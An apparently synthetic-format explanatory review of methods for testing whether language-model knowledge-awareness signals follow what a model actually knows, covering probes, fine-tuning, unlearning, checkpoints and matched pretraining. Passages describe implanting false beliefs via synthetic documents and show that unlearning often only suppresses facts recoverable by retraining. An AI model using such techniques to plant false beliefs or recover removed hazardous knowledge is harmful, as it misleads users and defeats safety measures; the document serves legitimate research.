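# Changing what a language model knows while asking it the same questions: tests with fine-tuning, unlearning and training checkpoints

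## Why is predicting a model's errors not proof that it monitors its own knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, and its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, come to store many facts. The model answers "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France, but when the user asks for the birth year of a minor provincial politician, it will often give a wrong year just as fluently. Researchers call such wrong answers hallucinations or confabulations.

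A model's knowledge state is the set of facts that a given version of the model can produce when asked. Many papers look for knowledge-awareness signals, which are quantities, taken from the model's output or from inside the network, that indicate whether a question falls inside that set, ideally before the answer appears. Several of these signals predict errors well, but this doesn't prove that the model monitors what it knows, because a signal may only reflect how hard the question is. Difficulty can be judged without access to the model's knowledge, just as a teacher can guess which exam questions a class will miss without checking what each pupil knows.

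### The main signals

The simplest way to predict a model's errors is to ask the same question several ways and check whether the answers agree, which requires no access to the network's internals. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) did this with statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", each in five wordings, and took as the model's answer whichever country on a fixed list made the statement most probable. If four of the five wordings give Afghanistan, the agreement score is 0.8. In every model the paper lists, a variant that also uses the model's probability for the winning answer tracked accuracy better than a single wording did. With this variant, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, fell from about 15 percentage points to 2.

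Another method is to ask the model directly, for example "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no", and measure how much more probable it makes "yes" than "no". Small models are bad at this. Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, leans towards "yes" even for names it can say nothing correct about.

Other signals come from inside. At each layer the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off them, here whether the coming answer will be right. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the plainest probe there is. They took the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had produced any of its answer. They averaged these over the questions it went on to answer correctly, averaged them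 again over the ones it got wrong, and drew the line from one average to the other:

w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the activation vector for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The further along the line a question falls, the more likely the model is to answer it correctly. A line learned from general trivia also predicted correctness on questions about which country a town is in and when a notable person was born, but it did little better than chance on school mathematics problems.

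The last kind of signal relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Because so few directions are active at once, a single one (a "feature") often corresponds to something a person can name.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched such dictionaries for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had Gemma 2 models supply attributes of each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names, and kept the features that scored well on all four types. One of these is active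 on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while its counterpart for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These features have effects. When the team artificially strengthened the unknown-name feature, the 2B chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. A different feature, found in an earlier Gemma chat model and active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance.)

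So refusal depends at least partly on these features, but they may not measure what the model knows. "Joordan" is an odd string, and a detector of odd strings connected to refusal would behave in much the same way. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features fired more often on these than on older ones, which odd spelling can't explain. But the new songs have different names from the old ones and are presumably less famous. The team also warns that this kind of awareness need not imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

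### A footnote from 2022

This worry dates from the start of the modern literature. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic's models of the time, up to 52 billion parameters, and introduced two signals that later work still uses. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when it sees a question again with its own proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(IK), for "I know", does not use a proposed answer. The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, through an extra output, to predict how many would be right. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

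P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. After training on trivia alone, it also reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on a task of completing the last word of a passage. The high scores may not show that the model monitors its own knowledge because, as a footnote early in the paper points out, it might be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data, and trained each to predict the probability that it would answer a question correctly, called P(IK). The two models agreed on most questions, so the useful comparison was on those that exactly one model got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on its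 own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was therefore about 0.06 higher on the questions that only it got right.

The six-point difference is small, and it could also arise because each predictor learned from its own model's record. If A happened to be better at literature, for example, a predictor would learn this from the questions and A's results alone, without access to A's internals. The team also trained predictors of each model's record starting from the other model's weights, which helps test this explanation. Predictors of A scored almost the same from either starting point (0.8633 from A's weights and 0.8631 from B's), but predictors of B scored higher from B's own weights (0.8717) than from A's (0.8460). The paper calls the results mixed but encouraging.

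### How much the question gives away

Topic is a question-side shortcut, meaning a property of the question that predicts correctness without reference to the model's state. Fame is another, and it may matter most for questions about people. A famous person's name and dates appear often in a model's training data, so the model tends to answer questions about that person correctly. A probe that detects only fame will therefore separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and it could do so from another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that, on ordinary test sets, other models' activations predict a model's correctness about as well as its own do.

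Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, add some less obvious cues that can predict errors. One is the form of the question. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions in one dataset and 40% of those that ask for a number. Another comes from faulty answer keys. ParaRel, a set of factual prompts, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so the correct answer "mathematics" counts as an error. A probe can then learn that questions about fields of work are often marked wrong, regardless of what the model knows about Bernoulli.

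Nobody can list every such shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect. They call the estimate the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. First they record which questions LLaMA gets right. Then they feed the same questions to sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a classifier to predict LLaMA's successes from sBERT's vectors. The classifier never sees anything of LLaMA's interior, and sBERT, they assume, is too small to hold many facts of its own. The AUROC it achieves is the AQE, and they subtract it from the AUROC of a probe on LLaMA's own activations:

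awareness ≈ AUROC(probe on the model's activations) − AUROC(classifier on sBERT's vectors)

Across six datasets, classifiers that saw only the question predicted the model's errors with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83. The highest score was on ParaRel, where the question-only classifier reached 0.826 and the probe 0.888, leaving a gap of about six points that awareness could explain. The question-only classifier's only information about LLaMA was its past results, yet it achieved about 84% of the probe's margin over chance.

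When the team tested on topics that had not occurred in training, the question-only score on ParaRel fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. Most of the headline performance had therefore come from knowledge of topics, but the gap between the two scores grew to almost 13 points, so some of the probe's performance had another source. On Explain, a set of requests for longer descriptions, the same change of topics instead cut the gap from about 15 points to 7.

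The subtraction is rough and can underestimate or overestimate awareness. It underestimates awareness when the question and the model's state carry the same information, because it credits all of the overlap to the question. Overestimation seems more worrying. An encoder as small as sBERT may not capture that an unremarkable-looking name belongs to a celebrated chemist, while a large model's activations very likely do. The subtraction then counts any predictive value of fame that sBERT's encoding leaves out as awareness.

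A stronger encoder helps with this, and Cencerrado and colleagues used one from OpenAI for the question-only predictor they compared with their probe. On the trivia dataset used to train both, the question-only predictor did slightly better than the probe. On new datasets, the probe outperformed the best other method by 10 to 22 AUROC points on birth years and 5 to 18 on towns. They take this as evidence of a real, transferable self-assessment. The result is evidence that the probe doesn't just rely on shortcuts specific to one dataset. It is weaker evidence that the probe doesn't rely on fame, because obscure towns and obscure politicians are obscure in much the same way, so a probe that detects obscurity would work on both.

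### A check on small models

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a set of 784 questions to remove one particular shortcut. Many test sets mix easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a probe can succeed by noticing the year. Kazei's set, ConfabQA, adds obscure older facts that the training data probably contained but that a small model is likely to miss, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. (It was Rod Steiger; Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, names someone else.)

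The probe reads the activations just before the answer begins. It is compared with four classifiers that use only the prompt: one uses the words, one uses simple numerical features of the text, one adds the subject area, and the last also adds a label for how hard the question-writer expected the question to be. The gain is the probe's accuracy minus that of the best classifier. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gain in predicting correctness was 2.4 percentage points on all questions and 3.0 on the older ones. On the obscure ones, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the best classifier. Scores varied by three to six points between subsets of the data, so these gains are hard to distinguish from zero.

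The same probe did better at telling refusals from wrong answers, beating the prompt by 7.4 points on Qwen. That signal is internal, but it isn't obviously about knowledge, because the probe was largely detecting the next word. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into words, the ten strongest were all forms of "as".

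The Qwen results don't generalise to Llama 3.2 3B, though. Llama gained 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA over the best prompt-only classifier, while Qwen gained 4.4 and 9.6. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a Qwen model larger than the Llama one gained only 5.8 on PopQA. Kazei suspects the training recipe, because Meta describes a stage for Llama 3 that teaches the model to refuse questions it answers confidently and wrongly. Fame could in principle explain Llama's 25-point gain on PopQA, since a word-counting classifier can't learn which names are famous from a few hundred questions. But Qwen's activations presumably carry information about fame too, and they helped far less.

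The study is limited to four models of at most four billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers, including Llama's. Nobody had systematically checked ConfabQA's answer key beforehand, and a later automated audit of 400 items flagged 22 for a wrong answer or a false premise and 43 as ambiguous. Kazei also acknowledges that hand-made text features probably understate how well the question alone predicts errors.

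### Holding the question still

That concession applies to every control of this type. Each one removes only the properties of the question that its question-only classifier can detect, and a better classifier might always detect more.

An example in Kadavath and colleagues suggests another approach. Their 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% to the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. But the new information was text in the prompt, where any reader of the prompt could see it.

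Suppose instead that training puts the fact into the model's weights. The prompt is then identical before and after training, and the hall of fame's obscurity, the topic and the form of the question are unchanged. A fixed predictor that sees only the question must give the same score both times, whatever shortcuts it uses. If a signal gives a different score, the difference must come from what training did to the model.

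## How can two versions of a model be made to differ in what they know?

Researchers have four main ways to make two models differ in what they know. They can teach an existing model new facts, train it to lose facts it already has, compare copies saved at different points in its original training, or train two models from scratch on text that is identical except for chosen passages. The questions stay the same in every case. Every method also changes something besides the target facts, so the choice between them depends largely on which side effects a study can tolerate.

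Researchers can also easily mistake a change in what a model says for a change in what it knows. A model can learn to complete one sentence without being able to use the fact in it, and it can stop giving an answer that is still stored in its weights.

### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller body of text. The obvious way to add a fact is to train on the question together with its answer, but this also teaches the model how to answer questions in general and can teach it bad habits.

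Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on correct answers about either the better-known or the lesser-known half of the facts in a dataset. On new questions, the better-known half gave higher accuracy, by 7% on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and 6% on PopQA. Their explanation is that a model that has stored a fact weakly can reduce its training error by ignoring the person's name and giving a typical answer for that kind of question, such as "actor" for any question about an occupation. They prove that this can happen in a simplified one-layer model, where an answer goes wrong once

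attention to the name ≤ d / S

Here S measures how strongly the model has stored the link between the name and the right answer, and d is a constant. The link is intact, but the model doesn't attend to the name enough to use it. Ghosal and colleagues worked with facts that were already in the models' original training data (pretraining). A newly invented fact starts out even more weakly stored, so the risk is presumably greater.

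The alternative is to train on documents that mention the fact in passing, as most pretraining text does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, using synthetic document fine-tuning. They start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. One of their false facts is that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F, not 350°F. A language model then lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. The team put a fixed tag in front of each synthetic document, mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to predict the text. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the fact in answer to unrelated questions.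 *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact and trains on them only once.

The documents need to vary. Slocum and colleagues compared varied documents with paraphrases of the description and concluded that variety was a key reason their models could apply a fact in new settings. Paraphrases can also work better than exact copies. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a suite of models for studying memorisation, includes one eight-billion-parameter model trained on repeated invented biographies and another trained on paraphrases of them. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying the other details, at least for biographies with many repeats.

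Fine-tuning can update all the weights or only a small addition to them. Slocum and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W, learns two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner width of 16 hold about 131,000 between them. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which makes before-and-after comparisons convenient. The adapter may still affect more than the target facts, because the altered matrices process every prompt. The main results in *Believe It or Not* all come from LoRA, so it is unclear whether full training would implant facts more firmly.

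Invented facts are the cleanest starting point because a model can only guess them before training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, paired randomly generated names with random birth years. To check that the facts were independent, they trained a model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. It chose the right year from four options at most 31.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

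A model that gets a real fact wrong before training may still partly know it. Training on a false claim about the real world has to replace an old answer instead of adding new knowledge. Claims about events after the model's training data ended avoid this conflict, and Slocum and colleagues included some. However, they chose surprising real events and trained the model on claims that these hadn't happened. The model often found those claims plausible before being trained on them, so its agreement afterwards is weaker evidence that it learned anything.

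### Training a model to lose facts

Unlearning starts from a forget set, here questions x with answers y, and adjusts the weights until the model stops producing those answers. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the standard losses. Ordinary training minimises −log π(y | x), where π is the probability the model gives to the answer. Gradient ascent reverses the sign:

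L_GA = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

Minimising this pushes the answer's probability towards zero. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further, and training goes on damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the answer. The usual remedy is a second term computed on a retain set, which is text that the model should still handle well:

L = L_GA + λ L_retain

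The retain term can be the ordinary training loss, or a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities. The constant λ sets its weight.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, slows the runaway process itself:

L_NPO = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π / π_ref))

Here π_ref is the answer's probability under the model before unlearning, β is a positive constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The intuition is easier to see from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. For each answer, NPO's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

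2r^β / (1 + r^β), with r = π / π_ref

At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1, so the two methods begin identically. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 by the time the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. NPO therefore gives less and less weight to answers that it has already made less likely.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on activations instead of answers. On text about the topic to forget, it pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction. On other text, it holds them close to their original values:

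L_RMU = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_retain) − h_ref(x_retain)‖²

In this loss, h is the activation vector, h_ref is the corresponding vector in the original model, u is the random direction, c sets how far to push h, and α weights the second term. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the input is about the topic.

The simplest option is to fine-tune the model to say "I don't know". This is ordinary training with a refusal as the correct answer:

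L_IDK = −average of log π("I don't know" | x)

This loss does not require the weights to lose the fact. Some knowledge-awareness signals also consist of an output that the loss trains directly, so training with it is a poor way to test those signals.

Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU and "I don't know" training as attempts to suppress it. Suppression stops a model from stating a fact while the information remains in its weights or activations. They classify each method by what its designers intended, which may differ from what the method achieves.

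Unlearning methods with the same aim can leave a model knowing different things. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) took a model that knew facts about 50 famous people and trained it on passages containing false claims about them, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. They then used different methods to make the model unlearn those passages, and tested it on 1,051 facts. Gradient ascent removed the false answers but mostly failed to bring back the true ones. NPO restored most of the true answers, though it did worse on facts the original model had been unsure of. Checking only that the false answers were gone would not distinguish the two results.

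### Comparing checkpoints

Some open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Checkpoints are the cheapest source of pairs of model versions, because the developer has already paid for the training. They all share the same architecture, and no experimenter has trained the model to say or avoid anything about the target questions.

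The drawback of comparing checkpoints is that the later one may also write better, follow instructions more reliably and answer a different range of questions. The type of training text can change as well. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. Checkpoints from before and after that switch therefore differ in the kind of text they have seen as well as the number of facts.

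Models forget as well as learn during training. In some of the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues inserted the test material only during the first quarter of training, and by the end the models no longer showed that they had memorised it. An experimenter can therefore look for questions that only the earlier checkpoint answers correctly, as well as questions that only the later one does. A signal that just rises with general ability would go up on the forgotten questions, when it should go down.

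### Training matched models from scratch

The cleanest comparison is between two models trained identically from the start except for some chosen text. The Hubble suite includes standard models trained on an ordinary web corpus and perturbed models trained on the same corpus plus book passages, test questions and invented biographies. Its core models have one or eight billion parameters, and each size was trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

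Wei and colleagues first deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the passages they planned to insert. They then randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To insert a copy, they picked a training sequence, placed the passage in a gap between two documents and cut the sequence back to its original length. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models trained with the insertions did no worse on general benchmarks.

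This design allows two comparisons. The first is between the two models, which get the same question about an inserted biography, though only the perturbed model has seen the answer. The second is within the perturbed model, where questions about passages randomly assigned zero copies serve as controls. Because the biographies to insert were chosen at random, the target and control questions should be balanced in fame, topic and difficulty. That balance is very hard to achieve with facts a model learned from the web.

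In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text, training 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without documents on areas of biology that could help someone cause harm. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On multiple-choice questions about the filtered topics, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. When the team scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is about chance. The average score on general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

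A right answer on the multiple-choice test doesn't prove knowledge, because always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy on the original question set. Even after the team discarded the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, the filtered models did better than chance. The training-data filter also removed a good deal of harmless biology, so these pairs are less closely matched than Hubble's.

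Both approaches require a lot of computation. The Hubble project used about 200,000 GPU-hours, and each *Deep Ignorance* training run took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The filtering added less than 1% to that, so nearly all of the computation goes into training a second model. These demands also limit how far the results apply to commercial systems. Hubble's larger corpus is one-thirtieth the size of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.

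### Testing whether a model has learned a fact

The most basic check is to change the wording of the prompt. Hubble's training data included invented biographies, such as one of Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona. When the prompt repeated a biography up to the missing detail, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus supplied the detail with nearly 100% accuracy after training on only 16 copies of the biography. When the prompt gave only the person's name, accuracy was much lower. A test that repeats the training text can therefore overstate how well a model will answer later questions.

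Changing a question's format between training and testing can even reverse the effect of training. Wei and colleagues inserted some puzzles from a test called WinoGrande into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model on them as sentences to complete. The more copies of these puzzles the model had seen, the worse it did on them. A study of knowledge-awareness signals therefore has to check knowledge with the same kind of prompt it uses to measure the signal.

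A reversed question needs its own label as known or unknown, because the same material can look absent or partly learned depending on the direction of the question. Hubble's training text also included chats between users with randomly assigned names. The models did hardly better than chance at picking a user's personality description from ten options when given the username. When given the description instead, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats it had seen 64 times.

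A more demanding check is whether the model uses the implanted fact when answering questions about something else. Slocum and colleagues asked their cake model about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which should be higher if ovens run hotter and wear out sooner. Neither question mentioned baking temperature. Models trained on synthetic documents usually answered in line with the implanted fact, except when it was blatantly false. A method that edits selected weights directly did poorly.

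Models that had only read the claim in their prompt also did well, but they often abandoned it when another model argued against it. The document-trained models mostly kept believing it, even after the instruction "You were just finetuned on something false". Training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists helps somewhat, but in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* models trained this way still gave up their beliefs more easily under repeated challenge than document-trained models did.

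Internal measurements alone can't establish whether a model knows an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe tended to classify these as true both after document training and after prompting alone, even though the prompted models easily gave the claims up. Behaviour can also be inconsistent. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether such a model "knows" the law depends on the question, which is a good reason to define a knowledge state by what the model can produce when asked.

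### Testing whether a fact is gone

Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of removal. Suppose that Y is the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the model's weights and U for the unlearning process, removal is complete when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In plain terms, the weights after unlearning would be no different if the true answer had been the other year.

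Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on the others. The retraining contains no information about the test facts, so if accuracy on these returns, the information must have been in the weights all along. They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

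recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Guessing inflates this rate somewhat, since a model with no knowledge would still score at least 25% on four-option questions. But 88% is far above that, which suggests unlearning had mostly hidden the facts.

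For the invented birth years, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was lower (below 35%) for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so experiments that add and then remove invented facts may not generalise to pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

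A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed either. Each fact might be hidden in a different way, in which case retraining on some wouldn't recover the rest. Low probe accuracy isn't proof of removal, since Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models have low accuracy even though other methods can still recover the information.

Later work mostly agrees that common unlearning methods suppress knowledge more than they remove it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that current methods tend either to damage the model's general performance or to leave knowledge that changing the prompt's emphasis can recover. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same concern. Changing the last stage of the network, which turns activations into words, can make the output reveal almost nothing about a fact,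 but how much information about it the activations contain depends on the earlier layers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports some progress. It finds that existing methods mainly alter the dominant directions in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores, and that a method aimed at the weaker directions significantly reduced recovery.

Unlearning can also remove too much. Wei and colleagues tried to erase half of the biographies that appeared 256 times in the training data of Hubble's largest perturbed model, while keeping the other half. The standard model, which was not trained on any of these biographies, set the target for success. All three methods they tested also reduced performance on the biographies meant to be kept, and none reached the target.

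Suppression makes it harder to say how a knowledge-awareness signal should change. If the model still stores an answer it no longer gives, a signal that reflects stored information should stay high, while one that predicts the coming answer should fall. Either result is ambiguous unless the experimenter has measured how much information remains.

| Method | What changes | What else changes | Cost | Is there a no-knowledge reference model? |
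|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new facts | The model gains chosen facts | Answering habits, style, and possibly older knowledge | Low to moderate: thousands of documents and one training run | Yes for invented facts: the model before training |
| Unlearning | The model stops giving chosen answers | Related facts, general ability, and the tendency to refuse | Low to moderate, plus retraining to test for remaining information | Usually not for pretraining facts; yes if a version from before the model learned them exists |
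| Checkpoints | The model gains and loses many facts | General ability and sometimes the mix of training text | Very low if the checkpoints are public | Only in part: an earlier checkpoint lacks much else too |
| Matched training from scratch | One model sees chosen text and the other doesn't | Very little with small random insertions; more when a filter removes whole documents | Very high: at least one extra pretraining run | Yes: the model that never saw the text |

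## What result would show that a signal follows knowledge?

Suppose researchers teach a model new facts, and a confidence signal then rises on questions about those facts. The rise alone is weak evidence that the signal follows knowledge, because the training may have made the model more confident about everything. To check, the researchers need a second group of questions whose answers the training did not supply.

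### Comparing two changes

An experiment of this kind produces four averages. In this invented example, the signal is a confidence score between 0 and 1.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target questions (answers taught) | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| Control questions (answers not taught) | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |

The estimated effect is the change on the target questions minus the change on the control questions:

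effect = (target after − target before) − (control after − control before)

effect = (0.75 − 0.30) − (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.35

The signal rose by 0.10 on the control questions, whose answers were not taught, so about 0.10 of the rise on the target questions would probably have happened without the teaching. The remaining 0.35 is specific to the taught facts. Comparing only the final scores would have given a difference of 0.05, because the control questions started much higher.

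Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it on Pythia checkpoints to measure memorisation. They recorded how much the model's log-probability for a batch of text changed between the checkpoint just before training on that batch and a later one. They subtracted the change over the same period for text the model never trained on. A study of knowledge-awareness signals can do the same with a confidence or probe score in place of the log-probability.

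The method assumes that training on a fact has no effect before the training starts, which is easy to guarantee if the "before" copy predates all of the target training. It also assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had taught the target facts. This is harder to guarantee, because if the taught facts are biographical and the control questions are about geography, practice with biographies could raise confidence on the target questions alone, and the formula would include that increase in the effect of the facts.

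The scale of the signal can also change the sign of the effect. If the target signal rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and the control signal from 0.90 to 0.95, the formula gives an effect of +0.10. But a score of 0.90 has little room to rise, so many researchers would rather compare log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). On that scale the target rises by 0.65 and the control by 0.75, which gives an effect of −0.10. The safest remedy is to start both groups at the same level, for example by inventing a set of facts and choosing at random which half to teach.

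### What the rival explanations predict

A positive difference rules out some explanations of the signal but not all. To tell the remaining explanations apart, we need a third group of questions, about people whose names appear in the training documents without the fact being asked about.

| What the signal reflects | Fact taught | Only the name trained | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | No change | No change | No change |
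| General confidence | Rises | Rises equally | Rises equally |
| Familiarity of the name | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Knowledge of the answer | Rises with accuracy | No change | No change |

Familiarity with a name is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because teaching a model a fact about someone nearly always involves repeating the person's name. The known-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found might respond to the repetition alone. A good test would teach the model that an invented diver comes from Phoenix, then ask for her home city and her year of birth. If the signal rises as much for the year of birth as for the city, but the model can supply only the city, the signal is following familiarity with her name.

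Real signals may well mix several of these. Suppose that in the example above, the signal also rises from 0.30 to 0.55 on questions where only the name was familiar from training. Then, of the 0.45 rise on the taught facts, 0.10 is general, 0.15 comes with familiarity with the name, and the remaining 0.20 is specific to the fact.

A signal that follows knowledge should also change in proportion to accuracy. If accuracy rises from 10% to 70% on the target questions and stays at 60% on the controls, the accuracy effect is 0.60. The signal's effect of 0.35 is a little over half of what we would expect from a perfectly calibrated confidence. (A confidence is calibrated when, for example, 70% of the answers given with confidence 0.7 are right.) Probe scores aren't always probabilities, so it makes more sense to compare their changes across groups of facts. If the model saw one group of facts four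 times and another 16 times, and learned three times as many facts from the second group, the average signal should have risen much further on that group.

Training also never teaches the model every fact, and the facts it fails to learn are a useful comparison. The model has read documents about them too, so the names in them should be roughly as familiar as those in the facts it learned. A signal that follows knowledge should rise on the learned facts and stay low on the others.

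### Contrast sets

In a developer's original training, nobody chose which facts the model would learn between one checkpoint and the next. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a contrast set, made up of the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and the other answers incorrectly. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the paper compares a checkpoint 40% of the way through pretraining with the final one. The contrast set contained 753 of the 4,960 trivia questions, of which the later checkpoint answered 527 correctly and the earlier one the other 226.

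Each question in the set gives a pair of confidences, p₊ from the checkpoint that answers it correctly and p₋ from the one that answers it incorrectly. The paired sign metric is

Δ₀ = average of sgn(p₊ − p₋)

where sgn is +1 if the difference is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 for a tie. A signal that is higher for the right checkpoint on 70% of questions and lower on 30% scores 0.40. A predictor that sees only the question gives both checkpoints the same number, so it ties every time and scores 0, however well it judges difficulty.

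A signal can still score well on this metric without tracking individual facts, because the later checkpoint is usually the one that answers correctly. In the Olmo example, a signal that always favours the later checkpoint scores (527 − 226) / 753 = 0.40. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a balanced version, which averages the metric for the questions the model learned with the metric for those it lost. The same signal then scores +1 on the learned questions and −1 on the lost ones, for an average of 0. The lost questions partly serve the same purpose as control questions in a fine-tuning experiment.

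Contrast sets are small, and Wang and colleagues discard any with fewer than 500 trivia questions. Even with 500, the standard error of Δ₀ for a worthless signal is about 0.045. Lucky guesses can also add questions to the contrast set when no knowledge has changed. If two versions of a model guess independently on a four-option test, exactly one of them will be right on 37.5% of the questions neither knows. Wang and colleagues asked for written answers, which are much harder to guess.

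Choosing questions for disagreement may also select for grading mistakes. One author checked 50 contrast-set questions by hand and found that every reference answer was correct, though three were incomplete.

Ashuach and colleagues used a similar subset to compare different models, keeping the roughly 20% of questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly. On these questions, a probe trained separately for each model can still learn which subjects that model is good at, as in Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models. A single signal applied unchanged to two checkpoints can't do this, because it isn't fitted to each checkpoint's right and wrong answers.

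### Why confidences need rescaling

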